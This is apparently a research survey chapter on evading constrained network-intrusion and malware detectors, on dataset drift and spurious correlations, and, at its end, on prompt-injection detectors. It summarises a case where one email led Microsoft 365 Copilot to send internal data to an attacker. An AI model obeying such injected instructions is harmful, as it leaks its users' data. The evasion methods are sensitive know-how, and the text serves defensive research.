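A covariance matrix describes how features usually vary together, but network traffic also follows rules that always hold. Intrusion detectors often classify flows, which are summaries of the packets two computers exchange, including how many bytes each side sent and how long the exchange lasted. In every real flow, the smallest packet can't be larger than the average one, the average packet size must equal the total bytes divided by the number of packets, and only TCP traffic can have TCP flags.

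### What covariance misses

Covariance represents one kind of rule exactly. If four fractions always add up to 1, their sum never varies, so an ellipse based on Σ allows no change to it. Covariance doesn't capture most other rules. It treats a rise and a fall of the same size in the minimum as equally likely, although only the rise can push the minimum above the average. It also assigns a single slope to each pair of features, which doesn't suit ratios such as average bytes per connection. If a computer has sent 3,000 bytes over three connections, one more connection that sends nothing lowers the average by 250 bytes. With the same total over thirty connections, it lowers the average by only about 3 bytes.

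Covariance also penalises rare changes that the rules permit, such as a computer sending a hundred times its usual traffic.

### One record, several forced changes

Suppose a detector summarises the connections a computer makes in one minute to port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. The computer makes three connections and sends 400, 600 and 2,000 bytes over them. An attacker wants to raise the number of connections to four.

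| Feature | Original | Only the count changed | One 5,000-byte connection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total bytes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Smallest connection | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Largest connection | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The middle column is impossible, because four connections averaging 1,000 bytes would total 4,000 bytes. In the last column, one action changes four features. It also changes the packet counts, because a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, so the new connection needs at least four packets.

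The rules also restrict the direction in which features can change. An attacker who can only add connections can raise the count, the total and the maximum, or lower the minimum, but can't do the reverse. If the detector treats a large maximum as suspicious, the attacker can't lower it by adding connections.

### How FENCE keeps a record valid

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, built these rules into a gradient attack. They group features that must change together into families, and choose one representative feature for each family. The attack then works as follows:

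1. It computes the gradient of the detector's malicious score and finds the modifiable feature with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative in the direction that lowers the score. In the botnet data, each port has a family, and its representative is the number of packets sent in a connection. The attack first adds a fixed number of connections on that port.
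3. It updates the rest of the family. It moves values that fall outside a permitted range or ratio to the nearest limit, and recalculates minimums, maximums and averages.
4. If the record is now further from the original than the attacker's budget allows, it halves the step and tries again. A feature with no family changes on its own, and the attack then projects the record back within the budget.
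5. It repeats these steps until the detector labels the record benign or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Finally, it converts the record into the log entries that would produce it.

Some limits come from the protocol, such as the maximum of 1,500 bytes per packet. Others, such as the permitted durations, come from the training data, so they may exclude traffic that an attacker could send.

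### Botnets and malicious domains

The botnet experiment used CTU-13, a public collection of traffic from a Czech university. Some of the traffic comes from computers infected with botnet software, which lets an attacker control them remotely. Chernikova and Oprea computed 756 features over 17 groups of ports and let the attacker change the 432 that describe sent traffic. They trained a neural network on two recordings of a botnet called Neris and tested it on a third, where its F1 score was 0.97.

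The attack succeeded on 99% of the malicious examples at a Euclidean distance of 16. The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a random malicious example above a random benign one. It fell from 0.98 before the attack to 0.93 at a distance of 8 and 0.12 at a distance of 12, where the detector usually scored the altered botnet traffic as less suspicious than benign traffic. In one successful attack, the infected computer opened 12 extra connections on port 443, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes. The attacker can direct such connections to a server he controls and leave the botnet's other activity unchanged.

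A second experiment used a company's records of the web domains its computers had contacted. The detector used 89 features, and the attacker could change 31 of them. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 412 malicious domains at a distance of 20. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a standard method from image recognition that ignores dependencies.

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| FENCE, lowering the score within a fixed budget | 98.3% |
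| FENCE, with a penalty on distance instead | 79% |
| Random choice of features | 91.7% |
| Random choice of features and amounts | 57% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98%, but with invalid records |
| Carlini–Wagner, with dependent features corrected afterwards | 2 of 412 |

One invalid record listed a single computer with 233.56 connections to a domain, but an average of 59.94 connections per computer. With only one computer, the two numbers must be equal. Correcting such errors after the attack almost always undid the evasion, so the attack needs to satisfy the dependencies while it searches.

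Not all of FENCE's examples are practical. In one, the domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that this feature is hard to change and say that an engineer can exclude it. They also had no raw web traffic for this dataset, so they could check the arithmetic of the altered records but couldn't generate traffic that would produce them.

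Adversarial training with FENCE examples reduced the attack's success rate to 16.5% at a distance of 20 and left the detector's AUC on unaltered data at 0.89. Training took 11 passes through the data, each lasting about seven hours. Chernikova and Oprea tested the hardened detector with the same attack they had used to train it, so a different search might succeed more often.

### Learning rules from examples

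Someone has to write FENCE's rules for each application. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) instead inferred rules from data using Leslie Valiant's method. The method starts with every rule of a given form and deletes any that a training example breaks.

Suppose the data contain four combinations of protocol and service: TCP with SSH (remote login), TCP with DNS (domain lookup), UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP (clock synchronisation). Two of the rules that survive are:

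- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS

Together they reject SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the two combinations that never occurred.

If each rule may list nearly all of a feature's values, the surviving rules accept only the exact records in the training data. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the other extreme for their experiments and limited each rule to one value per feature, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. In the example above, no such rule survives, so the attacker could use all six combinations. "TCP or DNS", for instance, fails on NTP over UDP.

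The method also sorts continuous features into ranges, so it can learn that a large total goes with a large average, but it can't express the exact formula that connects them.

To repair an invalid record, Sheatsley and colleagues used DPLL, a search algorithm that assigns values one at a time and backtracks when they break a rule. The search could change at most 20% of the features, starting with those that satisfied the fewest rules. If it found no valid record, they counted the attack as a failure.

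They tested this on NSL-KDD, an intrusion-detection dataset based on traffic from the 1990s, and on a set of 10,000 legitimate and phishing web pages. Up to 82% of the examples from ordinary PGD attacks broke the learned rules. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%. Part of this gain came from rejecting the phishing examples that could not be repaired, about 40% of them.

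Sheatsley and colleagues then designed an attack that changes one influential feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and DPLL could repair almost all of those that did. Much of the protection the rules seemed to provide therefore came from testing with an attack poorly suited to them.

Rules learned from the NSL-KDD training set also wrongly rejected 1.7% of the unmodified test records. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest using such violations as a sign that traffic has changed. Some rules described attackers' habits, such as spreading failed connections over many destinations during a network scan. The learning method can't distinguish such a habit from a protocol requirement, because neither has an exception in the data.

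### Turning rules into a search target

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, kept hand-written rules but made them reusable across applications. Their framework converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys it:

- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b)
- a = b becomes |a − b|
- "both rules hold" becomes the sum of their penalties, and "either rule holds" becomes the smaller one

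In the impossible record above, the average is 1,000 but the total divided by the count is 750, so the penalty is 250. An attack can reduce this penalty gradually, which it could not do with a check that returns only "valid" or "invalid".

Two attacks use the penalties. C-PGD subtracts them from the loss that ordinary PGD maximizes. MoEvA2 is a genetic search for examples with a low malicious score, a small distance from the original and a low total penalty. The table shows results for a neural network trained on the botnet features from FENCE, with 360 rules and 389 malicious examples.

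| Attack | Valid records | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver to restore validity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure to the number of rules, whose gradients can point in opposite directions. FENCE also follows gradients, but it avoids this conflict by updating a whole family of features at once. It succeeded on 99% of examples with the same features, although the networks and attack budgets differed. A tester who tried only the first three attacks could easily have concluded that the rules made this detector secure.

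MoEvA2 succeeded on only 5.41% of examples against a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The low rate may be partly due to the search method, because a forest's score changes in steps and many small alterations leave it unchanged.

Retraining the neural network on MoEvA2's examples cut the attack's success from 100% to 0.8%, even though the attacker had four times the distance budget used in training. Simonetto and colleagues also added artificial constraints. For pairs of important features, they created a new yes/no feature that is 1 when exactly one of the pair is at or above its average. The attacker then had to keep the new feature consistent with the original two. MoEvA2's success fell to zero against the neural network but rose slightly, to 6.63%, against the random forest.

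The artificial rules hinder only an attacker who edits feature vectors. If the attacker changes real traffic instead, the detector calculates the new features from that traffic, so they are automatically consistent. The new features may still help by changing what the network learns, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the harder search.

### Do valid inputs have to be safe?

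Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that rules make a detector naturally harder to attack. When they enforced the rules at every step of an attack, the valid records around some inputs formed small, separate groups, and moving from one group to another was hard. They argue that tests that ignore the rules exaggerate the threat. A newer experiment with packets supports them. PANDA attacks intrusion detectors by altering the time between packets. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that PANDA-style changes became less effective when researchers saved the altered traffic as a packet file and read it back in.

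But FENCE and MoEvA2 show that enough evasive records can obey the rules for an attack to succeed. A validity check won't catch these records, because the attacks are designed to produce valid ones. The two sets of results are compatible, since the rules can eliminate most of the changes a careless attack would try and still leave one that works. The best attack that obeys the rules matters more to a defender than the rules' average effect on attacks that ignore them.

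Rejecting records that violate the constraints helps most when attackers submit the features themselves, as applicants do on a loan form. A network sensor calculates the count, average and maximum from the packets it observes, so these values are always consistent. Checking them can expose a bug or a tampered log, but not an attacker who sends real packets. The constraints limit that attacker whether or not the defender checks them. The defender can add protection by training the classifier on attacks that satisfy the constraints, which greatly reduced evasion in both botnet and domain detection.

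### A separate price for each feature

Rules specify which changes are possible, but not how difficult or expensive they are. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that lets an engineer rate the difficulty or expense of raising each feature separately from that of lowering it. For example, spammers can buy new domain names more cheaply than they can rent new servers, and malware authors can remove a digital signature far more easily than they can add one from Microsoft. The engineer bases these ratings on knowledge of the attacker's work, whereas covariance-shaped training takes its limits from the data.

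The method applies to groups of decision trees. A tree sorts examples with a series of tests such as "is this feature below 10?", and ordinary training picks the test that best separates the classes. Suppose an attacker can raise the feature by up to 5 but lower it by only 1. Examples from 5 up to 10 could then cross the threshold upward, and those from 10 up to 11 could cross it downward. Chen and colleagues' algorithm assigns each of these uncertain examples to whichever side makes the separation worse, then chooses the test that performs best under that assignment. A feature that is easy to change leaves many examples uncertain, so the tree tends to rely on features that are hard to change.

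On a dataset of links posted by Twitter spammers, the total cost of evading the best model was 10.6 times that of evading a model with ordinary training. The best model was also more accurate and raised fewer false alarms than an earlier robust method that allowed every feature to change by the same amount. Chen and colleagues measured evasion with an attack that finds the exact lowest-cost change to the features that succeeds, so a weak search can't explain the gain. Assuming a more powerful attacker during training generally lowered accuracy but didn't always make the model more robust, so the costs assigned to feature changes need tuning.

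The figure of 10.6 depends on the effort assigned to changing each feature, and the method adds up these values separately. In the flow record, one extra connection changed the count, total, average and maximum. Counting the effort for all four would overstate the attacker's work, as with the nine imported function names. An engineer could avoid this by assigning effort to actions, such as opening a connection, and using rules like FENCE's to calculate how each action changes the features.

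### Constrained attacks in recent benchmarks

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 models under CAA, an attack that combines a gradient method with the MoEvA2 search. *FraudBench* (2026) still describes *TabularBench* as the closest general-purpose benchmark for this kind of testing. The table shows the *TabularBench* results on the botnet data for five types of neural network.

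| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| TabNet | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The same 360 rules applied to all five networks, and their accuracy on unaltered data was similar, but their accuracy under attack ranged from zero to 95.3%, so the rules alone don't determine how safe a detector is. Adversarial training made VIME much more accurate under attack, but it made TabNet fail even on unaltered data, where its accuracy fell to 0.2%. Across the benchmark, the accuracy of ordinarily trained models under attacks that ignored the rules poorly predicted their accuracy under attacks that obeyed them.

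Attackers may not need to calculate a separate change for each record. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty et al., 2025) presents a method that searches for a single change that causes many records to be misclassified while each one still obeys the rules. The method penalises broken rules and adjusts the strength of each penalty during the search. On data that included network traffic, loans and industrial control systems, its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's, and it ran at least 45 times faster. It assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

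Silva and colleagues used their evaluation tool AURORA to show how invalid attacks can mislead a tester. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to classify network flows from four features, with 99.74% accuracy, and attacked 1,000 flows. The model's robustness score was 73 out of 100, which the tool labels "robust", under the strongest attacks that ignored the constraints. The score was 13 under attacks adapted to this kind of data.

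The score was higher because AURORA discounts unrealistic attacks. One unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of the verdicts, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can only contain 0 or 1. AURORA reduced its contribution to 0.12%, so two of the three parts of the robustness score showed almost no damage. An attack designed for tabular data changed 89.2% of the verdicts in 0.17 seconds, and AURORA did not discount it. Discarding invalid attacks is sensible, but a tester then has to replace them with valid ones.

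Even the adapted attacks may not correspond to real traffic. AURORA doesn't check that a flow's protocol and connection state are compatible, and Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) requires whole-number packet counts and no more retransmitted bytes than total bytes, but warns that the altered flows may still be impossible to send. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, applies no protocol rules to altered flows and therefore treats successful evasion as a weakness of the model, not as proof of a working attack. In the literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, only 13 studies account for which features an attacker can change, which values are valid and how features depend on each other.

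Learning the missing rules automatically is still difficult. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that extracts forbidden combinations of values from data and uses a logic solver to check and repair its adversarial examples. But *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* excluded CaFA from its tests because the extraction step couldn't handle the number of constraints in the datasets.

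## Malware collected over time: samples that are not independent

FENCE's rules connect the features of a single record, such as its total and its average, but malware files are also connected to each other. Malware writers often recompile, repackage or slightly edit an old program instead of writing a new one, so the resulting files share code and are not independent. Analysts call such a group of related files a family. Malware writers also change the distribution that files come from by reacting to detectors. When antivirus products start to catch a family, its writers change whatever gave it away, so the files that arrive in March depend partly on the verdicts from February.

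### How much 10,000 related files can tell

Suppose an engineer tests a detector on n malicious files to estimate its detection rate. The files fall into families of m, and the detector's results on any two files in the same family have a correlation of ρ. The estimate is then only as precise as one from

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent files, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. With independent files, the variance of the average result is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. In a family of m, each file also has m − 1 relatives, and each of these adds a covariance of ρσ². This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

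For 10,000 files in families of 100 with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 50.5 and the effective sample size is 198. If the detector catches 90% of the files, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 4.2 points. Collecting ten times as many variants from the same 100 families would raise the effective sample size only to just under 200, while 10,000 files from 1,000 families of ten would have an effective sample size of 1,818.

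Here ρ measures how strongly the detector's results on files from the same family are correlated, not how much code the files share. If the detection rate is 90% and ρ = 0.5, a detector that has missed one file has a 55% chance of missing another from the same family, compared with 10% for a file from a different family.

The formula assumes that all families are the same size, that every pair of files within a family has the same correlation, and that files from different families are uncorrelated. Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If one family has 5,050 files and 99 others have 50 each, the average size is still 100, but the effective sample size falls from 198 to about 8. Files from different families may also be correlated, because their developers use the same packing tools or respond to the same detector.

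The formula also applies only to averages, such as a detection rate. Training on the hundredth variant of a family may improve a classifier even if that variant adds almost nothing to the estimate of the classifier's accuracy. The formula doesn't account for drift either, so we may learn little about next year's families from even a million independent files collected this year.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

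In ten-fold cross-validation, a common way to test malware detectors, engineers split the data at random into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. If a malware family has only two files, there is a 90% chance that the detector has trained on one when it is tested on the other. If the family has 100 files, the detector has almost certainly trained on a relative of every one it is tested on.

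Detectors often encounter malware families missing from their training data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* uses Windows malware from 2024 in which 27% to 50% of each month's families were absent the month before. Suppose a detector catches 95% of files from known families and 60% of files from new ones. Testing on a random split would give a detection rate close to 95%, but if 40% of next month's files come from new families, the detector will catch 81%.

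A random split also puts files in the training data that are newer than some of the test files. The detector may be trained on malware from December and tested on files from the previous January, so its training data can include techniques that nobody had used in January.

### TESSERACT's rules

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

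- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, the malicious and benign files must come from the same span of time. The same should hold for the training data.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the real world, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

The third rule matters because researchers usually score detectors by F1, which depends on the proportion of malware in the test set. F1 combines recall, the share of malware that a detector catches, with precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. Its F1 is 0.71 if 10% of the test apps are malicious and 0.89 if 90% are.

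To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score f for each of N test periods and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σₖ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

AUT stands for "area under time". If F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the AUT is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A detector with a perfect score in every month has an AUT of 1.

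### How far published detectors fell

Pendlebury and colleagues tested the rules on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out the apps in between, which probably made the task easier than in practice.

They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. One of the detectors was Drebin, the linear SVM that Demontis and colleagues tried to harden. Another was MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses patterns in the calls between an app's functions. The table shows their F1 scores when the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

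| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% malware, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% malware, trained on the past only | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 90% malware, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% malware, trained on the past only | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, putting the apps in date order cut Drebin's F1 score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. With 90% malware, the decline almost disappeared. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test, so the high scores in the last row are weak evidence that either detector works well. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from cross-validation on data that were 86% malware.

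A neural network that used Drebin's features had an AUT of 0.64 over the two years, compared with 0.58 for Drebin. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that linear SVMs may put too much weight on a few features that later become obsolete, much as Pomerleau's steering network relied on the roadside ditch.

A test over more years didn't support the idea that neural networks stay accurate for longer. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps and tested on 2015 through 2018. Drebin's AUT fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.39 in the fourth, and the neural network's fell from 0.69 to 0.37. Over all four years they scored 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation. In the first two years, both detectors lost recall while their precision stayed stable, as one would expect if the features of new malware increasingly resembled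 those of benign apps.

Performance fell less outside Android. A detector trained on three months of Windows files from the EMBER collection had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its performance fell mainly in January 2018, and EMBER's samples from that year were chosen to include more evasive malware. A PDF detector had an AUT of 0.97, but its test lasted only ten weeks.

A split by date removes the near-copies and introduces real change in malware at the same time, so these experiments can't show how much of each fall is due to either one.

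### When the two classes come from different places

Researchers usually collect malicious and benign files from different sources, such as a malware archive for one and a separate archive or a new computer for the other. Any difference between the sources then helps predict the label. This creates a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to what makes a file malicious.

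Suppose all the malware in a training set is from 2014 and all the benign apps are from 2016. A function that Android introduced in 2015 appears only in the benign apps, so the detector treats a call to it as strong evidence that an app is harmless. Testing on randomly held-out apps from the same collection will seem to confirm this, because those apps have the same gap in dates. An attacker can lower an app's malware score by adding one call to the new function.

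TESSERACT's second rule is meant to prevent this. When Pendlebury and colleagues broke it by taking malware and benign apps from different periods, Drebin's F1 was 0.77, compared with a realistic 0.58. But in the larger dataset, Kan and colleagues found that mismatched periods lowered Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30. A shortcut raises the score only if it still predicts the correct label in the test data, so a low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

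### Empty space as evidence

Some detectors use a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes instead of hand-picked features, so the network can use any difference between the classes. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two such networks, MalConv and BBDNN, depend on parts of a Windows program that should be irrelevant. These parts include the slack space, which is the unused bytes a compiler leaves between sections of a file to align them, and the DOS header, which remains only for compatibility with old systems.

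They used integrated gradients, a method that moves from an empty input to the real file in steps (here 50) and adds up how strongly each byte affects the score along the way. They then squared these contributions and calculated each region's share of the total. The test files were 210 malicious programs, 30 from each of seven types, and 210 benign programs from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation.

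| Network and files | Program code | Slack space | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN, benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

The code had the largest share in every case, but slack space came close when BBDNN classified benign files. If the bytes in slack space really influence the classification, an attacker could exploit them with almost no effort, because changing unused bytes doesn't affect what the program does.

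The experiment doesn't establish that last step, since Perasso and colleagues didn't alter the slack space and check whether the verdicts changed. They also didn't adjust for the size of each region, so slack space may have a large share in system files partly because those files contain more of it. The different sources of the 420 test files can't have caused the networks to rely on slack space, because both networks had already been trained on EMBER. Finding the cause would require training the same network on collections with and without a difference in slack space.

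### High accuracy that stays in one dataset

Islam and Khan (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, trained five types of decision-tree ensemble on the permissions that apps request. Their two datasets were PerMalDroid, with 1,168 apps, and NATICUSdroid, with 29,332. The malware in NATICUSdroid came from one archive and the benign apps from another.

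| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PerMalDroid | PerMalDroid | 89–90% |
| PerMalDroid | NATICUSdroid | 85–87% |
| NATICUSdroid | NATICUSdroid | 97% |
| NATICUSdroid | PerMalDroid | 69–73% |

Detectors trained on NATICUSdroid, the larger dataset, did better than those trained on PerMalDroid when each was tested on its own dataset, but worse when each was tested on the other. The NATICUSdroid detectors caught only 52% to 60% of PerMalDroid's malware. Permission to read the phone's status was the most influential feature in both datasets, but in NATICUSdroid it mostly counted as a sign of malware, while in PerMalDroid its effect depended on the app's other permissions.

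Islam and Khan also found that 59% of the malicious apps missed by a NATICUSdroid-trained random forest had permissions closer to those of a benign training app than to those of any malicious one. The same was true of 6% of the malicious apps it caught. This fits the idea that the larger dataset covers too few kinds of malware, though the two datasets also differ in other ways, including which permissions they record.

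### Splitting by family and by date

An engineer can separate the effect of near-copies from the effect of time by running three tests. The first splits the samples at random. The second puts each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data but mixes the dates, so any drop in performance from the first test comes mainly from having no related samples in the training data. The third splits the samples by date and shows performance on the mix of old and new families that a detector would meet in use. Old families should stay in the third test because they keep circulating, but the engineer can report detection rates for known and new families separately.

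The same grouping gives a more realistic margin of error. To see how much the detection rate varies, the engineer resamples whole families instead of individual files. This doesn't require a value for ρ or families of equal size. Benign files need grouping too, since ten versions of one program are no more independent than ten variants of a virus. The approach also works for other kinds of groups. For prompt-injection detectors, the natural group is the dataset that a prompt came from.

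Settings such as the decision threshold must follow the same rules. Pendlebury and colleagues chose theirs using data from the last four months of the training year, without looking at the test period.

### A shared effect for each group

Grouped splits change how a classifier is tested but not how it is trained, so a family of 100 files still has 100 times the influence of a single file during training. In *Learning Classifiers When the Training Data Is Not IID*, Dundar, Krishnapuram and colleagues (2007) studied training data that come in batches, where examples may be correlated within a batch but not between batches. They simplified existing statistical algorithms for large datasets and were surprised to find that the simpler algorithm was also more accurate.

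A standard statistical model for such data adds a random effect to the score:

score = w·x + b + u_g + e

Here u_g is the same for every example in group g, and e is separate noise for each example. If u_g has variance τ² and e has variance σ², two examples in the same group have a correlation of

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

after accounting for their features. Equal variances give ρ = 0.5. When the model estimates the weight of a feature that all members of a family share, a family of 100 then counts as about two independent files.

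Malware families fit this model poorly, because every file in a family has the same label. The shared effect u_g can then explain the label by itself, leaving w poorly determined. Medical data don't have this problem, since scans of one patient can show both diseased and healthy tissue. Months or download sites would make better groups for malware, as long as each contains both malicious and benign files. If all the malware comes from one source and all the benign files from another, it is impossible to tell from those data alone whether a feature indicates malice or origin.

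A related method uses the groups when making predictions. In *Using Local Dependencies within Batches to Improve Large Margin Classifiers*, Vural, Fung and colleagues (2009) developed three algorithms that classify a batch's examples jointly, so that clear cases can help settle doubtful ones. In a 2006 version by Vural and colleagues, two such algorithms were significantly more accurate than an ordinary SVM on three medical diagnosis problems. A malware detector could jointly classify files that arrive together or share most of their code, which might also help against an attacker who keeps resending one misclassified file. But an attacker could try to deceive the detector by surrounding a malicious file with harmless ones, a risk that doesn't arise in medical diagnosis.

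### What it costs to keep up

Careful training cannot give a detector information about malware families that appear later. Kan and colleagues compared several ways to update their two Android detectors each month. In active learning, analysts label only the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence, and these go into the next round of training. The table shows AUT over the four test years.

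| Monthly update | Apps to label | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All apps | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first 1% of labels brought almost half of the possible gain. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, the 1% would take 25 days of work spread over four years, while labelling everything would take almost seven years. Even then, neither detector reached its cross-validation score.

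Another option is to set uncertain apps aside for manual review. This raised AUT only to 0.54 for Drebin, with 29,391 apps left for analysts to check, and to 0.61 for the neural network, with 35,127 left to check.

Both approaches rely on the detector's own uncertainty to select apps for review. If an attacker changes an app just enough to cross the decision boundary, the detector will be uncertain about it, and analysts may soon label it. But an attacker who changes the app further, for example by transplanting more benign code, can make the detector classify it as benign with high confidence, and neither approach would then select it.

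### Adapting with few labels or none

Some methods try to adapt a detector without any new labels. CORAL, which Islam and Khan tested, changes the old training data so that their covariance matches that of the new data:

x′ = (x − μ_old) Σ_old^(−1/2) Σ_new^(1/2) + μ_new

The first matrix whitens the old data, and the second gives them the correlations of the new data. With a small constant added to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, this transformation raised the accuracy of one ensemble from 84.5% to 90.2% when it moved from PerMalDroid to NATICUSdroid, but lowered the accuracy of a random forest from 86.6% to 73.6%. In the opposite direction, which was harder, four of the five ensembles gained 3.5 to 5 percentage points and the random forest barely changed.

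CORAL can match how often permissions occur together, but it uses no labels from the new data, so it can't detect when a permission suggests malware in one dataset but not in the other.

Labels from the new dataset helped much more. Training on PerMalDroid's apps, using the 85 permissions that the two datasets share, gave about 91% accuracy on PerMalDroid. Adding all 29,332 NATICUSdroid apps to that training data lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 6.3 points. They outnumbered PerMalDroid's apps by more than 30 to 1, so the detector mostly learned NATICUSdroid's patterns.

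AdvDA, a detector for Windows malware, is trained on many old labelled files and a few new ones. It turns each program into an image and uses three neural networks. The first summarises the image, the second uses the summary to classify the program as malicious or benign, and the third uses it to predict whether the file is old or new. The first network is trained to produce summaries that help the second but make it hard for the third to distinguish old files from new ones. This is meant to make the classifier rely on patterns that old and new files share.

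### Attacks on a detector that adapts

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests whether AdvDA also resists deliberate evasion. Each month, the researchers retrained it on malware from March to May 2024, 500 labelled files from the current month, and older benign files, then tested it on files from the following month.

One attack, PGD, used full knowledge of the detector to change every pixel of a program's image slightly. The other, MalGuise, altered the program itself using only the detector's scores. MalGuise redirects some of the program's function calls through added code, which contains the original call and instructions that have no effect. It searches for the calls whose redirection lowers the score most.

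The researchers then retrained AdvDA on examples from each attack. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how much unaltered malware each version caught, averaged over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The PGD attack here could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Retrained on | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
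|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, up to 2 levels | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, up to 8 levels | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Adapting to drift gave no protection against PGD, and retraining on either PGD or MalGuise did little or nothing against the other. Retraining on small PGD changes cut the success rate of equally small PGD attacks to 3.2%, but larger ones still usually worked. Using MalGuise to alter the old files as well as the new ones raised robustness by less than two points and cut the detector's ordinary detection rate by more than half.

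The PGD results show how fragile the network is, but the altered images may not correspond to any working program. MalGuise is the more realistic threat, and its 12.9% success rate probably understates the danger. To compare all versions fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that every version had caught, so the test used the files that were easiest to detect. In one month, at the strictest setting, only 54 files qualified.

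The benign files came from clean installations of Windows and common applications. They had no collection dates, so the researchers treated them as unchanging and divided them between the old and new data. Without those dates, we can't check whether the experiment followed TESSERACT's second rule. The malware came from a separate daily feed, so some of the 70% detection rate could reflect differences between the two sources and might disappear if the benign files came from an ordinary office computer.

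## Prompt-injection detectors: trigger words and datasets of origin

Researchers who build prompt-injection detectors also tend to take their malicious and benign examples from different sources. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives these instructions in the same stream of text as the user's request, so it may follow the attacker instead of the user. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a case in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything.

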